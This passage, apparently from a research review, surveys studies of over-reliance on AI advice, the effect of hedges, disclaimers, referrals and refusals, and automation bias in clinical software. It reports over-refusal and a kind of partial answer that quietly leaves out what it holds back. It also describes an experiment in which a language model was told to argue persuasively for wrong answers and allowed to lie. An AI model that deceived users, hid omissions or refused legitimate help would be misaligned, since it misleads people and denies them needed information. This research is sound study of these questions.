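*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose the questions and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. For example, the model's unhedged answer was that the white and red uniforms were blue.

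In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. The drop also occurred when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Across the experiments without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. So the AI led people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and also to miss some they would otherwise have gotten right. Yet average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

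In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and kept the same pay if they declined to answer. In the experiment where people saw the rules again before every question, the incentive led participants with AI to decline 8% of questions, up from 2%. Participants without AI declined 41% under the same rules. If every response that was neither right nor declined is counted as wrong, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

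The financial incentive led people to ask the AI for help less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and to get more questions right. So they could disregard the AI's answer to some extent, but when they did, they mostly gave their own answer instead of admitting they didn't know.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that. Chatbots are often right about films, and several better-known models got most of these questions right, so participants could reasonably expect useful advice. The study shows that people will accept an answer they can't assess. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would still do so if the answer were "I'm not sure, but I think it was blue". Kim and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because its participants had to choose yes or no.

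### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this kind of behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and careful thought. In three experiments, 1,372 people took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled.

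According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and fell 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. Shaw and Nave report that using the AI made people more confident even when it led them into errors. Time pressure changed how well people did overall, as did giving them money and feedback for each question, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy in both cases.

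Surrender can nevertheless be a good policy. If an AI is right with probability *a*, those figures imply an average change in accuracy of

25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15 points,

which is positive whenever the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the gain would be 21 points. *research finds ai users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to llms* (2026) quotes Shaw and Nave as saying that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a system that is better than its users could improve their results.

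Following a chatbot's advice can be reasonable even when the answer is hedged. A person who takes paracetamol because a chatbot suggested it, despite an "I'm not sure", has probably made a good choice. Following the advice becomes a problem when it is wrong and the person has no way of noticing.

Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning tests, or enjoyed effortful thinking less. A vague hedge may also help these people least, because the reader has to work out what is wrong.

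### Feedback on whether the advice was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser after a few mistakes. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In most cases the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer and had allowed to lie.

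In the last discussion of the third experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that each participant had been most confidently right about. For some participants, the adviser had also argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier discussions. Among those who weren't told which answers were correct, 48% still gave up their right answer. An adviser with a perfect record persuaded 38%, and the difference could be due to chance. These percentages are approximate because they come from fewer than 100 students in total, but a person choosing at random in proportion to their doubt would have switched only about 3% of the time.

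Feedback made a large difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded only 21% at the end, while the one with the good record persuaded 67%. Trust tended to start high and fall when participants saw mistakes, but without feedback they couldn't be sure that an answer was wrong.

In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants rated the adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier discussions as more error-prone than the one that had been right. Yet on the last question, which they felt unsure about, the two advisers persuaded 89% and 90% of people. The instructions had even included a standing warning that the adviser "may not always be correct". Participants had some doubt, but it did not affect their decisions. A hedge that only adds to a reader's doubt could fail in the same way.

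The arguments also seem to matter. When the third experiment replaced the conversation with a single line stating the supposed correct answer, and gave no feedback, only 16% to 19% of people switched. This could help explain why the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested had a limited effect. The hedge changed the opening words, but the explanation and sources below it still supported the wrong answer. A reader who finds the explanation convincing may forget that the answer began with "I'm not sure".

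Conversation did help people recognise some false claims. In the earlier discussions without feedback, which also concerned questions people felt sure about, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. With the single-line hints, people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a longer answer gives everyone more material that could persuade them, but knowledgeable readers can also use it to judge the claim.

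An ordinary chatbot doesn't set out to deceive its users, so these rates are probably higher than a normal conversation would produce. But the lack of feedback is realistic. If the person on lisinopril takes ibuprofen for a week, they will notice whether their back feels better, but they won't feel a small rise in blood pressure, and without a blood test they may not notice early harm to their kidneys. If their back improves, the advice will seem to have worked, and they will have one more reason to ignore the chatbot's next "I'm not sure".

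## Disclaimers, referrals and refusals

Disclaimers, referrals and refusals signal a chatbot's limits without casting doubt on any particular statement. When a person on lisinopril asks about ibuprofen, a company's notice that its chatbot makes mistakes leaves the advice unchanged, a referral sends them to a doctor or pharmacist instead, and a refusal gives them nothing to follow.

### How repetition wears out a warning

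A warning changes what people do only if they notice it, understand it, think it applies to them, and act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes much the same sequence. Most readers can tell whether the ibuprofen packet's advice to ask a doctor about high blood pressure applies to them, because they know whether they have it. "AI can make mistakes" covers every answer, so readers have no particular reason to apply it to the one in front of them.

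People become less likely to notice a warning the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports that when people in a brain scanner repeatedly saw the same computer security warnings, activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing. The drop was smaller when the warnings changed their appearance. The notice under a chat box looks the same every time, so users may stop noticing it too.

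People who see the same warning repeatedly also learn that it rarely matters. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a new user checks the first ten. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Most users who check this way will therefore find no errors, and they could reasonably stop checking and miss the later ones.

California's Proposition 65 shows why companies add more warnings than they need to. It requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that leaves out a required warning risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day, while an unnecessary warning costs it almost nothing. Warnings have spread to car parks, hotels and furniture, and people can't easily tell a serious risk from a trivial one. A chatbot company has a similar incentive, because a needless notice only adds a line of small grey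 text, while a missing one could count against the company in court.

### Experiments with AI disclaimers

In the most direct test, Kıyak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned medical students using ChatGPT for diagnosis to see either the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning or no warning. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the warning made no significant difference to how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice.

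The same review describes an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025), in which 400 people solved logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. Some became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the AI.

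People may also doubt AI in general without doubting the claim they have just read. In Spearing, Gile and colleagues' *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), participants read a misleading article about tax cuts. Some then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, while others received different countermeasures. The paper concludes that the measures aimed at the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific misinformation.

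Stronger wording may not solve the problem. In the four experiments of *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice, while others received only information. The instruction helped in one experiment, made no difference in another, and tended to make performance slightly worse in the other two. It was also a much clearer instruction to check than a notice under a chat box.

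*But it sounded confident* reports mixed results for medical disclaimers, but its design could have hidden a real effect. Participants read 15 chatbot answers and said whether they would seek a second opinion. Only one of the seven answers with a disclaimer was wrong, compared with four of the eight without. People are more likely to want a second opinion on advice that looks wrong, so the extra errors would have raised the rate for answers without disclaimers. Among the answers with disclaimers, the one that told the user to ignore their heartburn had the highest share of participants who would seek a second opinion (88.7%). But 76.5% of participants thought this advice was inaccurate, so its content probably influenced them more than the disclaimer did.

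Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is not very informative. Todkar's survey of 52 people found no significant difference between a banner at the top, bold or ordinary text at the end, and no disclaimer. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the version rated most influential.

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. A Guardian investigation, which the Irish Examiner carried in February 2026 as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that health summaries initially appeared without a disclaimer. Users had to click "Show more" and read to the end to find a notice, in smaller, lighter type, that they should consult a professional and that AI responses may include mistakes. Google did not deny this, but said the summaries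 often recommend medical attention "when appropriate".

Critics in the article want the notice at the top and in full-sized type. That would help people see it, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to protect regular users for long. Google recommends seeing a doctor in some summaries and not in others, which could be more useful if it does so in the right ones.

Warnings seem to work better when they describe where the system fails. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review also covers, people who read descriptions of an AI's typical errors got better at spotting them in three kinds of task. For a medical chatbot, the equivalent might be "I often miss interactions between three or more medicines", if testing confirmed it.

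### When disclosure makes advice worse

Research on conflicts of interest suggests that a warning may do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers got a closer look and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of their students knew this.

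Advisers with honest incentives suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict of interest about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The students' own estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Students discounted the advice by about $6 when they knew about the conflict and about $3 when they didn't, but the advice itself was $4 higher after disclosure. Disclosure therefore left them with higher estimates than if they hadn't known about the conflict.

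Cain and colleagues gave two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may have felt that the warning gave them moral permission to exaggerate, and they may have exaggerated to make up for how much they expected people to discount their advice.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) ran experiments in which advisers gained if people followed their biased advice. When advisers disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

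Only part of this carries over to chatbots. The notice "AI can make mistakes" warns of errors but doesn't disclose what the company gains from the advice. A chatbot doesn't feel licensed by a notice on the page, and often has no access to it when answering. The pressure to comply should also be weak, because people usually consult chatbots in private and can ignore the advice without facing anyone.

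The people who run the company are more like the advisers in the experiment. After publishing a disclaimer, they might feel freer to release a model that makes more errors or to promote it more boldly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* points out that the organisation posting a disclaimer also markets its system, which can undo the scepticism the disclaimer is meant to create. Nobody seems to have tested whether a disclaimer changes what a company is willing to release. The closest parallel to the coin experiment would be a pharmacy's chatbot that recommends the pharmacy's own painkiller, with a line underneath disclosing that the product is the pharmacy's own.

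### Referrals

"See a doctor" is good advice when a doctor can do something the chatbot can't, such as a blood test or a physical examination. A pharmacist can likewise look through a bag of tablets and find the diuretic a patient didn't know they were taking.

The advice loses much of its value when a chatbot gives it to nearly everyone. Suppose 100 people describe their symptoms and 10 of them need a doctor. One chatbot refers all 100. Another refers 20, including 9 of the 10 who need to go. If a share *f* of people follow a routine referral and a share *g* follow a selective one, the selective chatbot gets more of the right people to a doctor when

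9*g* > 10*f*, or equivalently *g* > 1.11*f*.

If 35% of people follow a routine referral, the selective chatbot does better once 39% follow its referrals. It would also cause about 4 unnecessary visits instead of 32. People would have good reason to take rare referrals more seriously, but whether they do is an open question.

The 35% comes from referrals by human doctors. Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Referral Loop*, examined 103,737 attempts to schedule specialist appointments in a large American health system and found that 34.8% led to a documented, completed appointment. Some of the other patients probably went elsewhere or no longer needed to go, so the true share was likely higher. But these patients had a doctor's referral and someone trying to book the visit, while chatbot users usually have to arrange everything themselves.

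Comparable figures for chatbots don't seem to exist. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. The same gap hides what happens after a referral, since the company knows its chatbot recommended a doctor and the clinic knows who turned up, but nobody connects the two.

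Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *But it sounded confident*, at least half of participants said they would seek a second opinion after each answer that had a disclaimer, but they didn't have to phone a surgery, take a morning off work or pay for the visit.

When no doctor is within reach, a referral with no other advice works much like a refusal. The user can wait, guess, or rephrase the question until the chatbot answers it. Waiting is harmless for most sore backs but could be serious for a child with a fever. A referral does less harm if it comes with a list of symptoms that need urgent care and advice for the meantime, such as taking paracetamol until the pharmacy opens.

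A referral also affects who makes the decision. A user who follows it passes the decision to someone with a licence and a duty of care. If the user can't or doesn't follow it, they decide with less information than a direct answer would have given them, although the company can say that it told them to see a doctor.

### How people react to refusals

A chatbot can decline the ibuprofen question in several ways:

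| Kind of refusal | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't advise on combining medicines." | Nothing |
| Refusal with reasons | "I can't advise on this, because it depends on your kidneys and your other tablets." | Two things to find out |
| Redirection | "I can't advise on this, but the NHS has a page on who can take ibuprofen." | Somewhere to look |
| Partial answer | "Some painkillers can affect blood pressure, and there are several alternatives." | General information, with no sign that anything is missing |

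*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a way to classify refusals, cites an experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024) in which users rated brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than responses that gave information or redirected them. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, refusals were also associated with more challenges from users looking for information.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared all four kinds with a full answer. In the study, 480 Americans rated a total of 3,840 responses to requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on the motive. For instance, participants imagined asking for classic jokes either for a coffee-table book or to offend people. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Refusals that gave reasons or redirected the user fell in between, and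 those with reasons did slightly better, particularly on how open the chatbot seemed. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings, and people liked full answers best even when they imagined a harmful motive.

The partial answer, which was rated highest, has a drawback that the ratings don't measure. Zheng and colleagues defined it as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer that doesn't say the chatbot is declining. This may be a tactful way to respond to someone who wants to misuse a joke, but a person with a sore back who reads that "some painkillers can affect blood pressure" may think they have a full answer and stop looking. A flat refusal would annoy them more, but they would know they still needed an answer.

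Training may discourage partial answers. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models used them less often than other kinds of refusal, and that reward models often ranked them last. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Participants rated prepared responses from an imagined point of view, so the study provides little evidence about what people do after a refusal.

### What a refusal does to later decisions

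Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured the strain on users and what they did next. Their analysis covered 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each person picked an option, read the AI's advice and could then switch. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and for two decisions they saw only "No advice available." The researchers chose those two decisions at random, so the missing advice would have been as good as the rest.

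On the last two decisions, everyone received advice and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. At the end, they also asked participants about mental strain. The "experts" in the table are the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on self-rated experts (out of 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
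| Strain on everyone else (out of 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Self-rated experts who took later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else who took later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Going without advice made the task easier only for people who thought they needed little help. For everyone else the strain was the same, which supports neither the view that refusals relieve people nor the view that they burden them. This group also took later advice slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

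Among the self-rated experts, withholding advice at times seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it, perhaps because confident people tire of an adviser that always weighs in. When their first choice was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Those who sometimes got none accepted it 60.6% of the time before advice was first withheld and 67.2% afterwards.

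Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to the lighter strain, but they estimate that this explains only 2.3 percentage points of a gap of about 15. Part of the gap might arise because, on the two decisions where the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended an alternative to the other group. That alternative was sometimes no better than the person's own choice, which could be irritating. When the researchers checked, they found no sign that people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

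All the advice in this experiment was good, so accepting more of it did no harm. The same effect could be dangerous with a less reliable adviser. If a chatbot sometimes declines to answer, confident users might put more trust in the answers it does give, including wrong ones.

### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned to either comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 answered a risky technical question in full, then flatly refused a blunter request for the same information.

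The new method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. A model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. During training, each response to a safety-related request earns the reward

*r* = *h* · *s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general information with a pointer to a qualified professional scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general information. Because clear explanations of a refusal also count as helpful, this method gives models a reason to admit that they are holding something back, unlike the partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested.

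OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers who didn't know which model was which judged the responses to 2,000 real requests, all related to illicit behaviour.

| | Rated safe | Rated the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
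| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (trained on safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The comparison between the test models is fairer than the one between GPT-5 and o3, because GPT-5 is also more capable. It suggests that much of the gain in helpfulness came from the training method, with no loss of safety. When GPT-5 Thinking did give unsafe answers to requests related to biological risks, they were also less often seriously harmful: 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

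Automatic grading of about 9,000 requests gave similar results. On requests with clearly harmful intent, the test model trained on safe completions scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which gave a flat refusal 1 point, general safety information 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model could therefore gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusal, even if the advice was of no use to the user.

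*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction with a method that keeps a model's refusals in place while steering the rest of the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant had a similar aim. But better wording doesn't help when a model should not have refused. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites work by Pattison and colleagues (2026), who found that models may decline to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

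The ibuprofen question is harmless, so under OpenAI's scheme it should get a complete answer, and safe completions were not designed for it. The results are more relevant when someone asks how much of a medicine would be dangerous, because a worried parent and a person at risk could use the same words. OpenAI's reviewers preferred responses that offered such users some help, but they were judging only the text. The study did not track what users did with a partial answer.

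## What clinical decision support has shown

Doctors were taking advice from software long before people began asking chatbots medical questions. Much of the evidence on how they use such advice comes from clinical decision support, software that helps a clinician decide what to do for a particular patient. If a doctor prescribes ibuprofen to someone whose record lists lisinopril and a diuretic, the prescribing system may interrupt with a warning. Other systems mark suspicious areas on a scan, estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or suggest diagnoses.

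In nearly all clinical decision support systems, the clinician formally makes the decision. The reasoning, as Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) explain in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, is that the doctor uses the software to support their own judgment, knows the patient, and has the training to weigh a drug's benefits against its dangers. Chatbot companies rely on a similar arrangement when they tell users to check important answers, although few of those users have a doctor's training.

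### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because the software warned against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination and no warning appears. Hedges can help with errors of commission but do little about errors of omission, because a hedge can only qualify a statement that was made. If a chatbot never mentions diuretics, for example, there is no statement about them to hedge.

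Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine made-up cases on a simulated prescribing system. Every case came with a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software gave no support in three cases, warned about the dangerous medicine in another three, and in the last three missed it and warned about a safe one instead.

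| Support from the software | Cases in which students missed the danger | Cases in which students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students a great deal. But when the software missed the danger, students did much worse than they had with no software, although they had the same information about the patient. They seem to have treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe.

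The researchers had told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which was available from the alert itself. Students still followed most of the false alerts, even though this warning was clearer than "AI can make mistakes" and checking was easy. Every student got the warning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done worse without it.

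Whether such software does more good than harm depends on how often it fails. Count both kinds of error equally and let *r* be the share of cases in which the alerts are correct. Students made 0.565 errors per case without support, 0.136 with correct alerts and 1.421 with wrong ones, so the software reduces errors when

0.136*r* + 1.421(1 − *r*) < 0.565, or equivalently *r* > 0.67.

Software that worked in nine cases out of ten would cut these errors by more than half. The estimate is rough, because people may check less as software becomes more reliable, and then miss more of its remaining failures. The students were also inexperienced, and their mistakes could not harm any patients.

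*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of real patients whose heart tracings a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

### What experience and training protect against

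Inexperience explains only part of the problem. *Automation bias* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2026) summarises a 2011 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, who selected 74 studies from 13,821 papers in healthcare, aviation and other fields. Wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. At that rate, a doctor who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong alone would get about 25 wrong after bad advice. In the prescribing experiment, wrong decision support raised the risk of missing the danger by 58%.

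Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists with varying experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
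|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced group misread most of these mammograms. That group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but includes no unaided readings, so it exaggerates the harm if the radiologists would have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

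In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked less at these cancers when using AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that the lack of a prompt affects where trained readers look as well as what they conclude.

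Written advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

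Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others (a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Only three of the six cases had errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the drop in the flawed cases was about twice as large as these averages suggest. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

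The course evidently did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so it may still have reduced the damage. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not how they would have done on their own.

Other studies from 2026 found smaller effects in the same direction. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the esophagus that can lead to cancer, reports that examiners wrongly changed their decision 16.4% of the time after wrong advice.

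### When following the software is the better policy

These experiments include many wrong suggestions because studying how people respond to them requires it. In ordinary use, good systems are right more often, and following them can save lives. The largest trial that Sánchez covers randomised more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the extra detections don't seem to have meant missing others.

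In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI corrected junior doctors' initial diagnosis in 4.1% of patients but led them to reject a correct one in 1.5%. A hospital should not give up those corrections to avoid the errors, though the patients whose correct diagnosis was rejected might disagree.

Doctors have gained less from language models. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez also covers, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Oxford study found a similar gap between models working alone and members of the public using them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites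 a later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks that found a modest improvement.

Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily a clinician can check the advice. An AI that marks a spot on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, and checking the spot takes a few seconds. Checking a fluent paragraph that proposes a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the ibuprofen answers well. Like the mark on the mammogram, "unless you take a diuretic" points to a specific thing the user can check.

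Clinicians also don't always adopt what a language model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the paper presents as strong evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had copied a chatbot that mostly reached the conclusions they would have reached anyway.

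### Showing clinicians how sure the software is

A system that displays its confidence expresses uncertainty in numbers, as a chatbot does in words when it says "I'm not sure". Dratsch recommends displaying confidence levels as a possible safeguard in the RSNA release, and the Goddard review lists up-to-date confidence levels among the features that reduce automation bias. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on when people delegate questions to AI, cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed more accurately with an AI that showed its confidence than with one that didn't.

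The paper's own experiments were less encouraging. Confidence was a poor predictor of whether people switched their answers, and the quality of the explanation mattered more. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts pictures of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score, and similarly concluded that scores alone are "not sufficient to combat overconfidence". In some test cases, the model was wrong but gave a low uncertainty score, so the score itself was misleading. Five people are too few to settle the question, but confident errors also limit how useful hedges are in chatbots.

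The endoscopy study suggests that better warnings are possible. Examiners who wrongly changed their minds after bad advice tended to be less confident to begin with, and the AI's output was often unstable in the same cases. The software didn't display this sign of doubt, even though it would have been most useful in those cases. Nobody has tested whether displaying it would have prevented the mistakes.

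Software can also raise a clinician's confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, mostly upwards, in 19.2%. Some of this may come from seeing the same image twice, since no one did a second reading without AI. Counting only changed decisions would still miss cases where a doctor keeps a wrong diagnosis and becomes more confident in it.

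In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) argue that a system should go further than giving a confidence score and decline to make a prediction when its confidence is low or important data is missing. This is sensible only if the clinician can see that the system has declined. The breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing, and Challen and colleagues report that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A tired reader may take a blank screen to mean "no cancer found" when it means "unable to assess this image".

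The Goddard review lists another measure relevant to chatbots, giving clinicians information instead of a recommendation. That supports the list of considerations about ibuprofen, at least for people with medical training, because a doctor can turn "age, dose and other medicines matter" into a decision. Members of the public had much more trouble with such lists in the Oxford study.

### Why doctors dismiss most drug alerts

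Prescribing software in hospitals often produces far more warnings than the students saw, and doctors learn to click past them. Ridgely and Greenberg cite a 2007 review in which one study found that 11% of prescriptions set off an alert and that doctors went ahead anyway in 88% of those cases. Other studies found override rates of 89%. In another study, clinicians were asked about alerts as they appeared and called only one in nine helpful.

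Those override rates don't show that doctors were careless. Combining figures from different studies, 1,000 prescriptions would produce 110 alerts, about 12 of them helpful, and doctors would act on about 13. A doctor who acted on exactly the helpful alerts would override 89%, nearly the same rate as a doctor who dismissed 88% without reading them and heeded only one or two of the 12 helpful ones. Researchers therefore have to look at which alerts doctors override, and Sánchez warns against judging performance by override rates alone for much the same reason.

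Alert fatigue pushes doctors from the first pattern towards the second. If eight out of nine warnings are useless, reading each one carefully is a poor use of a busy doctor's time, and the valid warning looks just like the others. Ridgely and Greenberg quote reviewers who describe the important alerts as "buried in a sea of unimportant messages".

A sepsis warning system in hundreds of American hospitals had a similar problem. According to Sánchez, an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of the system's alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff would usually have been right to ignore an alert, but if they were reassured by the absence of one, they were relying on a system that missed most cases. No individual doctor could have worked out either figure, because each saw the alerts one patient at a time.

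### How fear of liability adds alerts

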